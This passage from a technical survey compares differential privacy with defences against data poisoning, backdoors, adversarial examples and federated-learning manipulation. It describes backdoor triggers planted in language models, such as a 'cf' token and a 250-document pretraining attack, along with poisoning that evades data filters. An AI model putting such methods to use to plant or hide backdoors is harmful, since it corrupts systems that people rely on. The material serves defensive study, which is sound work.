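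Xu and colleagues corrected these percentages for ordinary mistakes by subtracting the error rate on the same texts without the trigger. Otherwise, if a model already misclassified 10% of texts in the way the attacker wanted, a trigger with no effect would appear to succeed 10% of the time. Low accuracy can also make an attack look weaker, because a model that has learned very little may not have learned the backdoor either. When noise reduced the accuracy of Hong and colleagues' model by three-quarters, the attack's low success rate was weak evidence that a useful model would have resisted.

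Much of the robustness of PATE, the method based on noisy votes, also comes from steps other than adding noise, namely training the teachers on separate parts of the data and discarding examples on which too few of them agree. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, attacked image classifiers by adding a small patch to training images and changing their labels. PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and protection when they removed its noise, which also removed the privacy guarantee.

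DP-SGD did better than PATE when Razmi and colleagues required both privacy and protection. When the attacker poisoned a tenth of one class in CIFAR-10, DP-SGD with ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1% and reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for a model without DP. PATE matched that protection only without noise, and its accuracy was 85.0%. Razmi and colleagues also found that DP-SGD's results varied with the clipping length, the noise and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

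### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

In 2026, Waheed and colleagues extended their AMULET library to language models and tested DP-SGD against a text backdoor. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B to label snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. The training set, SST-2, has 67,349 records. In each poisoned record, the attacker inserted the letters "cf" at a random position and set the label to the one the attacker wanted. The table gives averages over five runs.

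| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

A model trained on clean data without DP was 95.8% accurate, so private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. It gave almost complete protection against 67 poisoned records but essentially none against 3,367, or 5% of the data.

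Waheed and colleagues attribute this decline to group privacy. That explanation fits the direction of the change, but not the number of poisoned records the attack needed. If δ was 10⁻⁵, then by a rough calculation with the bell-curve approximation, the guarantee would permit a 50% success rate with about 8 poisoned records at ε = 1 and about 2 at ε = 8. The attack needed several hundred in both cases. This gap is not surprising, because the guarantee covers the worst possible records and this attacker used simple ones.

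Changing ε made little difference to the attack. Its success rates at ε = 1 and ε = 8 differed by less than five percentage points at every poison count, and with 3,367 poisoned records it succeeded slightly more often against the more private model. Clipping is a likely explanation, since DP-SGD clips gradients at either value of ε. A run with clipping and no noise would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one. If clipping provides most of the protection, a developer worried only about backdoors could choose ε = 8, or no noise at all, and keep most of the accuracy.

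### The 250-document attack

In the pretraining experiments described at the start, Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. They trained 72 models, varying the size, the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned documents. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", so more complicated behaviour may take more documents.

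The result was similar in fine-tuning, where the backdoor had a more harmful goal. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Nobody appears to have published the same attack on a model pretrained with DP, but VaultGemma's settings allow an estimate of how much protection its guarantee would give. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the developers cut the text without regard to document boundaries, each poisoned document would touch 2.6 sequences on average. The 250 documents would then count as about 660 changes, far more than the few dozen that even the more careful estimate covers.

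The formula for pull and noise implies that 660 poisoned sequences, all pushing the model in the same direction at full strength, would have a combined pull about 14 times as large as VaultGemma's accumulated noise. A real attack would be weaker, because training on clean text counteracts it and the poisoned gradients shrink as the model learns the trigger, but the noise alone would still not hide it.

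A developer could in principle add enough noise to cover 250 documents. Suppose a backdoor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing by accident, and the developer wants that chance to be at most 1% after the attack. With VaultGemma's batch size and number of steps, this would take a noise multiplier of about 6, ten times the one VaultGemma used, and the model would probably be much worse.

More data would help, however. With the same batch size, number of steps and noise, a dataset ten times larger makes each sequence a tenth as likely to enter any batch, which cuts the poisoned records' influence to a tenth. If attackers still needed only about 250 documents, a larger dataset would therefore favour a developer who trains privately, provided the attackers did not use its size to insert more poisoned documents.

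The closest experiments have mixed results. In tests by Noor and colleagues, the attack recovered nothing from privately trained models, not even details repeated 50 times. In the AMULET test, 673 poisoned records were enough for the attack to work about half the time. There is also a limit to how much noise training can add, because a useful language model has to learn facts and phrases that a few hundred documents share, and DP-SGD has no way to separate these from a trigger that 250 documents share.

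### Mixing images

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested a private alternative to DP-SGD against poisoning. Their method, *DP-InstaHide*, changes the training images instead of the gradients. It averages k randomly chosen images and their labels, a technique called mixup, and adds random noise to the result. Each original contributes only 1/k of a mixed image, so a poisoned image has less effect and the same noise hides each original better. They proved that mixing k images makes ε at least k times smaller than adding the same noise without mixing.

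In one test, the attacker subtly altered 1% of the training images to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Mixing four images without adding noise cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker designed the poison around this defence. A related method, which generates several altered versions of each image and trains on the one the model handles worst, limited the informed attacker's success rate to 20%. Adding noise to that method stopped the attack completely.

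As with DP-SGD, the protection in practice was much stronger than the guarantee. With four images per mixture and noise of 16/255 of the pixel range, the theorem gives an ε of about 210 for a single pass over CIFAR-10. Even that figure assumes that the differences between any two images, summed over all pixel values, are at most 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if they range from 0 to 1, two typical images differ by hundreds and the true ε is far larger.

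Borgnia and colleagues also reported that the first version of the attack still succeeded 86% of the time against their implementation of DP-SGD. This result is not evidence against true DP-SGD, because their implementation clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient. They did this because their network normalised its activations across the whole batch.

### Defences built for poisoning

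Defences designed for poisoning can succeed where DP-SGD fails, if the attack matches their assumptions. Waheed and colleagues ran the same text attack against ONION, which uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words. ONION removed the trigger from every test input, and the attack's measured success rate stayed between 6.8% and 8.3% whether the attacker had poisoned 6 records or 3,367. Since no triggers were left, these "successes" were probably ordinary mistakes. ONION lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, much as DP-SGD did at ε = 8.

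ONION did less well in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of the datasets when the triggers were rare letter groups, including "cf". It succeeded at least 92% of the time on all four when the trigger was a biblical writing style, which leaves no single odd word for ONION to delete.

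Their own method, GradSentry, filters the training data before fine-tuning. It computes each example's gradient in the model's output layer and measures how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions. Poisoned examples tend to have a more even spread, perhaps because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output from them. Filtering cut the attack's success to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The filter tends to remove some clean examples too, and on one dataset they made up nearly half of the examples removed, but accuracy hardly changed.

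*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) takes a different approach. The developer plants a second backdoor so that the attacker's trigger and the developer's act alike, then neutralises both. This often kept the attack's success rate below 4%.

However, a filter can remove only the poison it detects. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences of this kind, including one that had another model paraphrase every training example. DP-SGD's main advantage over filters is that it doesn't have to detect poison, but it works only when few records are poisoned.

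Filters may have the opposite weakness and miss poison when there is little of it. Zhao and colleagues tested poison rates from 1% to 90%, whereas the 250 documents made up a far smaller share of the training text. A developer could therefore filter out large groups of poisoned records first, then rely on private training to suppress the few that remain. The filter would not have to catch every poisoned record. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an older filter missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples on one dataset, but the attack still failed.

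## Private training and adversarial examples

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a small change to an algorithm's input can change its output. In DP-SGD, the algorithm is training, the input is a dataset, and a small change means adding or removing one record. Developers can also apply DP to prediction, where the input is a single image or text and a small change means slightly altering its pixels or words. Adversarial examples are made by such alterations, so DP for prediction protects against them directly, while DP for training does not. Conversely, a classifier that withstands every slight alteration of an image may still have memorised its entire training set.

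### Treating an image as a database

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a defence called PixelDP, which treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. The classifier adds random noise to the image, or to the output of the network's first layer, and then computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and picks the label with the highest average score. The later layers receive only the noisy values, so their output has the same differential privacy guarantee, because post-processing preserves it.

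Suppose the noise gives (ε, δ)-DP for any change to the image up to size L, where size means the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. An attack of that size can lower the top label's average score s₁ to no less than (s₁ − δ)/e^ε. It can raise the runner-up's score s₂ to no more than e^ε s₂ + δ. The top label therefore stays ahead if

$$s_1 > e^{2\varepsilon} s_2 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

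Liu and colleagues later used the same test for poisoned records.

The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. That δ would be alarmingly high for protecting the privacy of a dataset, but here it only makes the test stricter. If the runner-up scores 0.05, the top label must score above about 0.56 to pass. Protecting against changes up to size 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

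On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PixelDP lowered the accuracy of a standard network from 77.5% to 68.3%. For 59% of the test images, the protected network's answer was both correct and certified against changes up to size 0.09. Under an actual attack of size 0.5, the undefended network's accuracy dropped to 11%, while the protected network's stayed above 60%. Certifying a prediction typically required about 300 draws of noise and took 42 times as long as making a single noisy prediction.

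Lecuyer and colleagues' defence does not protect the training data. They train with an ordinary optimiser, and their proof needs noise only at prediction time. They also add noise during training because a network trained without it performed badly on noisy inputs, with certified accuracy close to zero.

### Randomized smoothing, with an example

PixelDP's certificates are valid but much smaller than they could be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, lets the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. The answer cannot change under any alteration smaller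 than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(z(p_1) - z(p_2)\big),$$

where z(p) is again the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is the earlier formula for poisoned records under DP-SGD, with 1/σ in place of μ.

Altering the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so most noisy copies of the altered image could also have come from the original. The worst network for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Even for that network, the winner's share falls only to the area left of z(p₁) − d/σ, and the runner-up's share rises only to the area left of z(p₂) + d/σ. The two shares are equal when d = R.

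Suppose σ is 0.25, and 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "stop sign" and 5% get "speed limit". Then z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so the certified radius is R = 0.125 × 2.93 ≈ 0.37. An attack of size 0.2 could lower the "stop sign" share to 68% and raise the "speed limit" share to 20%. An attack of size 0.37 could bring both to 43%, so the certificate does not extend beyond that size. With the same percentages, PixelDP's test would certify a radius of only about 0.12, even with the most favourable ε and δ it allows.

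A change of size 0.37 could alter one pixel value by 37% of its range, or 100 values by 3.7% each. That is small for a photograph, since altering every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by one step out of 255 is a change of size about 1.5.

Larger radii need more noise, which costs accuracy. The table gives the results on ImageNet.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
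|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

As with backdoor triggers, these certificates do not cover small but conspicuous changes. For example, a sticker that changed 100 pixel values by half their range would have size 5.

Cohen and colleagues note that their proof no longer uses differential privacy. The connection remains through the trade-off curves described earlier, which compare the same pairs of overlapping distributions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses this connection to combine input noise with DP-SGD in one certificate.

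### Whether DP-SGD makes a model easier to fool

DP for training records gives no guarantee about altered inputs, but DP-SGD could still affect a model's robustness in practice. Early evidence suggested that it reduces robustness. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared two networks trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST, one with ordinary training and one with DP-SGD at an ε below 5. On unaltered images, the ordinary network was 99.1% accurate and the private one 96.5%. The researchers then changed each pixel by up to 0.1, using an attack that takes 40 small steps in whichever direction raises the loss. Accuracy fell to 80.4% for the ordinary network and 60.9% for the private one, widening the gap from under 3 percentage points to nearly 20.

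The private network was also more fragile even without an attack. On images with artificial fog, blur and similar damage, its average accuracy was 74.7%, against 90.7% for the ordinary network. Brightening the images cut its accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary network still scored 96.7%.

In a few settings, however, privately trained models seemed to resist attack. When Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping length, which also raises the noise, accuracy under a strong attack levelled off instead of falling to zero. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, suspected that gradient masking was the cause. Attacks like these follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If training leaves that gradient close to zero or erratic, the attack fails even though inputs that fool the model still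 exist nearby. This gives a false sense of security because an attack that needs no gradients can still find those inputs.

Boenisch and colleagues tested two network designs on MNIST. On one, with a clipping length of 10 and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3, the attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached full success, a typical sign of masking. On the other, the same attack did not plateau, and it fooled every private model more often than the ordinary one. Adversarial examples made for ordinary models also fooled private models more often than examples made for private models fooled ordinary ones.

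### The learning rate

Bu and Zhang (2022) argue in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that earlier researchers blamed privacy for poor adversarial robustness that was largely due to training settings. They trained private models at ε = 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, starting from publicly pretrained features. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The learning rate doesn't enter the privacy calculation, so every model in the table has the same privacy guarantee. The attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

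| Learning rate | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |

The learning rate with the best ordinary accuracy gave by far the worst robustness. A developer who accepted about 3 percentage points less ordinary accuracy would gain 54 points of accuracy under attack. People who train private models usually tune them for ordinary accuracy, because private training already reduces it, so they may well pick a fragile model without noticing.

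Ordinary training shows the same pattern. Its accuracy under attack ranged from 41.8% to 79.6% depending on the learning rate, and its most robust model was 94.3% accurate on untouched images. At their best settings, private and ordinary training were about equally robust, but private training was about 5 points less accurate on untouched images. Bu and Zhang report a 16-point lead for the private model against changes of up to 4/255, but a lead like that depends heavily on how the ordinary model was tuned. The attack in the table also relies on gradients, so gradient masking could have made some of the models look more robust than they are.

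Bu and Zhang's explanation is that clipping can move a classifier's boundary to a position where attacks cause fewer errors. When one class of points is tightly bunched and the other widely scattered, the scattered class produces larger gradients in ordinary training. These push the boundary towards the bunched class, to the position with the fewest errors on unaltered data. With very tight clipping, every example has equal influence, so the boundary can settle further from the bunched class, where it makes more errors on unaltered data but fewer under attack. Bu and Zhang prove that a private linear classifier in this position is the most robust of all linear classifiers against attacks of one particular size. The proof covers a single artificial data distribution and a model that learns only one number. The argument does not depend on noise, and in their simulations clipping without noise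 produced classifiers at least as robust as ordinary ones.

### How noise builds up in the weights

Noise is more likely to do harm. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small image network with m neurons for each of two classes, in a theory that also covers uneven accuracy between groups. They derive an upper limit on the model's loss under attack. For an attacker who can change each of the d input values by up to ζ, the limit is the ordinary loss bound plus a term proportional to

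$$\left(\frac{T C}{m} + \frac{\sqrt{T d}\;\sigma_n}{m} + \sqrt{d}\,\sigma_0\right)\zeta\, d.$$

Here T is the number of training steps, C the clipping length, σ_n the standard deviation of the noise added to the average gradient, and σ_0 the spread of the starting weights. The middle part comes from the noise added for privacy. Each step adds an independent draw of noise to the weights, and T draws add up to about √T times the size of one. This leaves the network with random weights unrelated to the task. An ordinary image hardly activates them, but an attacker can choose a change to the image that lines up with them.

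When a developer must keep to a fixed privacy budget, the middle part grows in proportion to T rather than √T. Longer training then requires more noise at each step, so σ_n itself grows as √T.

The theorem only gives an upper bound on the loss, so it does not prove that private training makes a model less robust. The term containing C grows with T even without noise, and the actual loss may be far below the bound. In the accompanying experiments, at ε = 3 with changes of up to 4/255, private models kept 95% accuracy on MNIST but only 3% on CIFAR-10, down from 58% without an attack. These results are also weak evidence, because the experiments include no non-private model and so cannot separate the effect of privacy from the difficulty of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

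The theory helps explain Bu and Zhang's table. DP-SGD multiplies the noise at each step by the learning rate before adding it to the weights, so a rate of 1/64 adds 32 times less noise than a rate of 1/2 over the same number of steps. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary models, trained without it, also became more fragile at higher learning rates.

### Training privately and then smoothing

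A developer who wants guarantees of both privacy and robustness can train with DP-SGD and apply randomized smoothing to the finished model. Smoothing only processes the model's outputs, so it uses none of the privacy budget. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) tried this at ε = 3 and found that it works badly unless the model is also trained on noisy images.

Their remedy, DP-CERT, makes several noisy copies of each training image. It averages the gradients of the image and its copies, then clips the average, so each record still contributes at most one clipping length and the copies don't change ε. Clipping each gradient separately would weaken the privacy guarantee, because a record with three copies could then move the sum of gradients by four clipping lengths. The table gives the share of test images that each smoothed model classified correctly with a certificate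 at radius 0.25.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT, noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% |

DP-SGD on its own resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary training on MNIST and slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, neither did usefully better than the 10% a model would score by giving every image the same label. The noisy copies made far more difference than the choice between private and ordinary training. They reduced accuracy only slightly, from 89.7% with DP-SGD alone to 87.6% on untouched CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial copies were barely more effective than random ones and take much longer to produce, so Wu and colleagues advise against them.

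The comparison leaves out an ordinary model trained on noisy copies, so it doesn't show how much privacy itself reduces certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was also pretrained on public data, which the privacy guarantee does not cover.

Wu and colleagues also looked at individual MNIST images to see where DP-SGD leaves a model vulnerable. For most images, the private model's loss was less sensitive to the pixels than the ordinary model's, but for a minority it was very sensitive. They suggest clipping is responsible because it shortens the long gradients of rare and difficult examples the most, so the model never properly learns them and remains easy to fool on similar inputs. Training on noisy copies made high sensitivity less common.

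### How adversarial training can expose training data

Adversarial training, the most common defence against adversarial examples, can weaken privacy. Tursynbek and colleagues report that experiments by Song, Shokri and Mittal showed several versions of adversarial training made models more vulnerable to membership inference.

Ordinary training optimizes a model to classify each training image correctly. Adversarial training also optimizes it to classify every slightly altered version of that image correctly, which ties the model more closely to the particular images it has seen. Boenisch and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting.

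Suppose a hardened model withstands small alterations on 90% of its training images but only 50% of new ones. An attacker can slightly alter an image and guess that the original was in the training data if the model's answer stays the same. This test correctly identifies 90% of training images and wrongly flags 50% of new ones. It would reveal almost nothing if the model were undefended and failed on nearly every altered image, whether or not the original was in the training data.

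The effect is not inevitable. Tursynbek and colleagues cite a proof by Hayes that an adversarially trained model can be either more or less exposed than an ordinary one, depending on the size of the alterations used in training and the number of training examples.

DP limits this leakage. The averaging in DP-CERT works for adversarial copies as well as random ones, so a developer can combine adversarial training with DP-SGD without weakening the privacy guarantee. At ε = 3, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 20% of members, however the model was hardened. Like poisoning, adversarial training might still bring real attacks closer to that limit.

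### Model inversion

Two papers from 2026 report that defences which reduce leakage also make models easier to fool. Both study defences against model inversion, and neither tests differential privacy. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct a typical input of some class. In these experiments, the model recognises faces and each class is a person. The attacker has the model's weights and an image generator, and adjusts the generated face until the model classifies it as the target person with high confidence. A separate classifier is used to check whether the reconstruction looks like that person.

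Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, examined three defences meant to reduce the information that a model holds about its training images. An attack produced an identifiable face for 88% of people when the network was undefended and for 19% with the best of the three defences. But the defended models were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a linear formula based on robustness accounted for 95% of the variation in leakage. Each percentage-point reduction in leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on adversarial examples, depending on the size of the alteration.

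They attribute this to the kind of pattern a model relies on. A network can recognise someone by visible features, such as the shape of the nose, or by faint pixel patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person. Relying on faint patterns makes reconstructions unrecognisable, but a small alteration can erase or imitate those patterns. To test whether this causes the trade-off, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training, rewarding a network for using these fragile patterns. Identifiable reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

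Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that many other defences that had seemed to contradict the formula had only disrupted the attack, much as masked gradients disrupt searches for adversarial examples. Some of these defences had reportedly leaked little with no loss of robustness. After they changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, measured leakage on one face dataset rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and for one defence it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

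The results also depended on which classifier was used to identify the reconstructed faces. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier identified 43% of the faces, but an adversarially trained classifier identified 90% of the same images. With the stronger attack and this second classifier, the original formula explained 74% of the variation across a wider set of defences and training methods, up from 32%.

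DP does not necessarily make a model fragile in the same way, because model inversion measures something different from what DP limits. In another experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the training photographs, so that the network could only memorise which name went with which picture. It got 99.6% of the training labels right and 0.1% of the test labels, and the inversion attack failed completely. Yet membership inference would be almost perfect on such a model, because anyone with a photograph and its shuffled name could check whether the model gives that name. DP with a small ε would rule out this kind of memorisation, which the inversion attack did not detect.

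A model trained with DP can also remain vulnerable to model inversion. If DP protects each photograph separately, the model may still learn a face that appears in a hundred of them, and an attacker may then reconstruct that face. Protecting all of a person's photographs together would limit this, but a face-recognition model has to learn each person's face. The trade-off may still affect DP indirectly, if noise and clipping make a model rely more on fragile patterns. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and Bu and Zhang's results suggest that the answer would vary with the learning rate.

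## Federated learning: hiding users' updates while stopping malicious ones

The earlier sections mostly assumed that one developer holds all the training data. In federated learning, the data stays on users' devices, so the developer can't inspect it, and a malicious user can send back anything. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, name Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri as products that combine federated learning with DP.

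Training runs in rounds. The server picks some users, say 24 out of 2,400, and sends them the current model. Each user's device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the change in the model's weights. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round.

An update can reveal much about the data used to compute it. With local DP, each device adds noise to its update before sending it, so users don't have to trust the server. With central DP, the server receives the real updates, clips each one to a maximum length and adds noise to their sum. Central DP needs much less noise because the server adds it only once to protect everyone. If 10,000 users each added as much noise as the server would, the noise in the sum would be about 100 times larger.

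Secure aggregation hides individual updates behind random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy have updates of 2, 5 and −1 for one weight. Ann and Bo secretly agree on the random number 40, Ann and Cy on 13, and Bo and Cy on 27. In each pair, one adds the number and the other subtracts it. Ann sends 2 + 40 + 13 = 55, Bo sends 5 − 40 + 27 = −8, and Cy sends −1 − 13 − 27 = −41. The server adds these up and gets the correct sum, 6, but the individual messages look random. The sum can still leak information about a user, so secure aggregation complements DP rather than replacing it.

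### Why robust averaging needs to see individual updates

Suppose five users send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for one weight. The average is 10.8, so one user ruins the result. The median is 1.0, so a server that uses the median can ignore the attacker. But if secure aggregation shows the server only the total, 54, the server can't calculate the median. It can't even tell that something is wrong, because five honest users who each sent 10.8 would produce the same total.

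Most defences against malicious users have this problem because they compare updates with one another. Some take the median for each model weight, some discard the extremes, and the well-known rule Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that no rule that combines updates as a fixed weighted sum, including a plain sum, can withstand even one malicious user.

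Near the end of training, an attacker can replace the shared model with a backdoored one by submitting the difference between the two, multiplied by the number of users in the round. The server divides this update by the same number when it averages, and honest updates are small by then, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's.

### How local noise helps a dishonest user

Local DP leaves the individual messages visible, but it gives a dishonest user more influence. Randomized response, the oldest local method, shows why. Each user has a secret bit, for example 1 for "has the disease" and 0 for "does not". The device sends the true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite bit otherwise. At ε = 0.1 it tells the truth only 52.5% of the time, so the raw count of 1s is always close to half and the server has to stretch the small difference back to full size. It does this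 by counting each report as

$$\text{a reported 1} \to \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}, \qquad \text{a reported 0} \to \frac{-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For an honest user, these values average to the true bit. But a user without the disease who ignores the protocol and always reports 1 adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1) to the estimated count, which is about 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. The same lie would add 1 in an ordinary survey.

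In a survey of a million people at ε = 0.1, 10,000 liars could raise the estimated share of patients by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point if nobody added noise. The honest users' noise would not hide this shift, because it gives the estimate a standard error of only about 1 point. With 1,000 liars, the shift would be about the same size as the standard error. Manipulation becomes a bigger problem than noise once the number of liars exceeds roughly the square root of the number of users.

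Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that better design cannot remove this weakness from local protocols in which each user sends a single message, with no further exchanges. In any such protocol, m attackers among n users can shift an estimated average by an amount proportional to m/(εn). Local DP makes each message almost independent of the user's data, so even a large change in the data changes the messages only slightly. The server therefore has to react strongly to small changes in the messages, including those an attacker makes.

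Attackers can do more damage when users have more possible answers. If each user reports one word from a dictionary of d words, attackers can distort the estimated frequencies about √d/ε times as much by breaking the protocol as by following it and only lying about their words. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, attackers who control roughly 1% of users can make the result useless. The best protocols for average gradients, which matter most in training, avoid the √d factor. However, Cheu and colleagues found that popular protocols for most tasks were much easier to manipulate than the best ones.

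Fake accounts make these attacks practical. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) considers attackers who can easily add fake users to a survey that ranks items by popularity. They can estimate each item's count from results the organiser has already published. An attacker who knows two items are nearly tied needs only a few fake accounts to swap their ranks.

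One defence looks for reports that honest noise would rarely produce. In some protocols a report is a string of bits, and the noise makes the number of 1s predictable. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) finds fake users by comparing the observed counts of 1s with the expected counts. The method does not work when each user reports a single value, and an attacker could probably evade it by sending strings that have a normal number of 1s but always set the target's bit to 1.

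It is safer if users don't add the noise themselves. In *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026), users send their values without noise to a shuffler, an intermediary that mixes up the reports, and trusted processors protect the data. A fake user can still lie about the value but can't exploit the correction for noise, so each lie affects the result only as much as it would in an ordinary survey.

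The amplification also shrinks as ε grows. At ε = 3, a lie in randomized response is amplified by a factor of only 1.05. Federated training often uses ε values that high, but its users send long vectors over many rounds, and a malicious user can skip the clipping as well as the noise.

### Backdoors in federated training

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2022), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro measured how both kinds of DP affect backdoors. For their main test, they divided handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset among 2,400 users, with 100 images each. Each of the 300 training rounds used 24 users, one of whom was an attacker. The attacker turned one corner pixel white in all its images and labelled them "0".

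For local DP, each user trained with DP-SGD, which protects single images. Central DP protected all of a user's data, so equal values of ε in the table do not mean equal privacy. With a length limit, the server clips each update.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Length limit of 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Length limit of 3 | 7% | about 90% |
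| Length limit of 5 and a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that DP stops backdoors better than length limits do. On this dataset, that holds only against the looser limit. The tighter limit of 3 stopped backdoors about as well as central DP at ε = 3 and kept accuracy 12 percentage points higher. Clipping seems to provide most of the protection here, as it did in several of the centralised experiments described earlier.

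On other tasks DP did reduce backdoors further, though the researchers report results for only one length limit per task. The most realistic task was predicting the next word in comments by 51,548 Reddit users, where the attacker wanted the model to complete three sentences about London in a particular way. The backdoors worked 78% to 83% of the time with no defence, 60% to 70% with a length limit, and 39% to 50% with central DP at ε = 1.2, a fairly strict privacy guarantee. Central DP lowered the share of words predicted correctly from about 19% to 16%.

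Another weakness of local DP is that it relies on the attacker's device to add the noise. When attackers skipped this step and honest users did not, backdoors worked better than with no defence at all, because clipping and noise limited only the honest users' contributions. With 30 attackers among 100 users, accuracy on normal EMNIST images also fell from about 96% to 76%. Central DP avoids this problem because the server clips the updates and adds the noise.

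The main argument for using DP instead of a plain length limit is that DP also protects privacy. In a separate test with four users, an attack by the server identified training images from the CIFAR-100 dataset with 91% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Local DP at ε = 8.6 cut this to 53%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 82% to 68%. Central DP can't protect users from the server, but at ε = 5.8 it cut the accuracy of a similar attack by another user from 75% to 52%, while a length limit only cut it to 74%.

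Neither kind of DP both kept the model useful and prevented an attacker from inferring a general property of a user's data. In the test, the attacker tried to infer race from a model trained to recognise gender in photographs of faces.

### Certificates that count users

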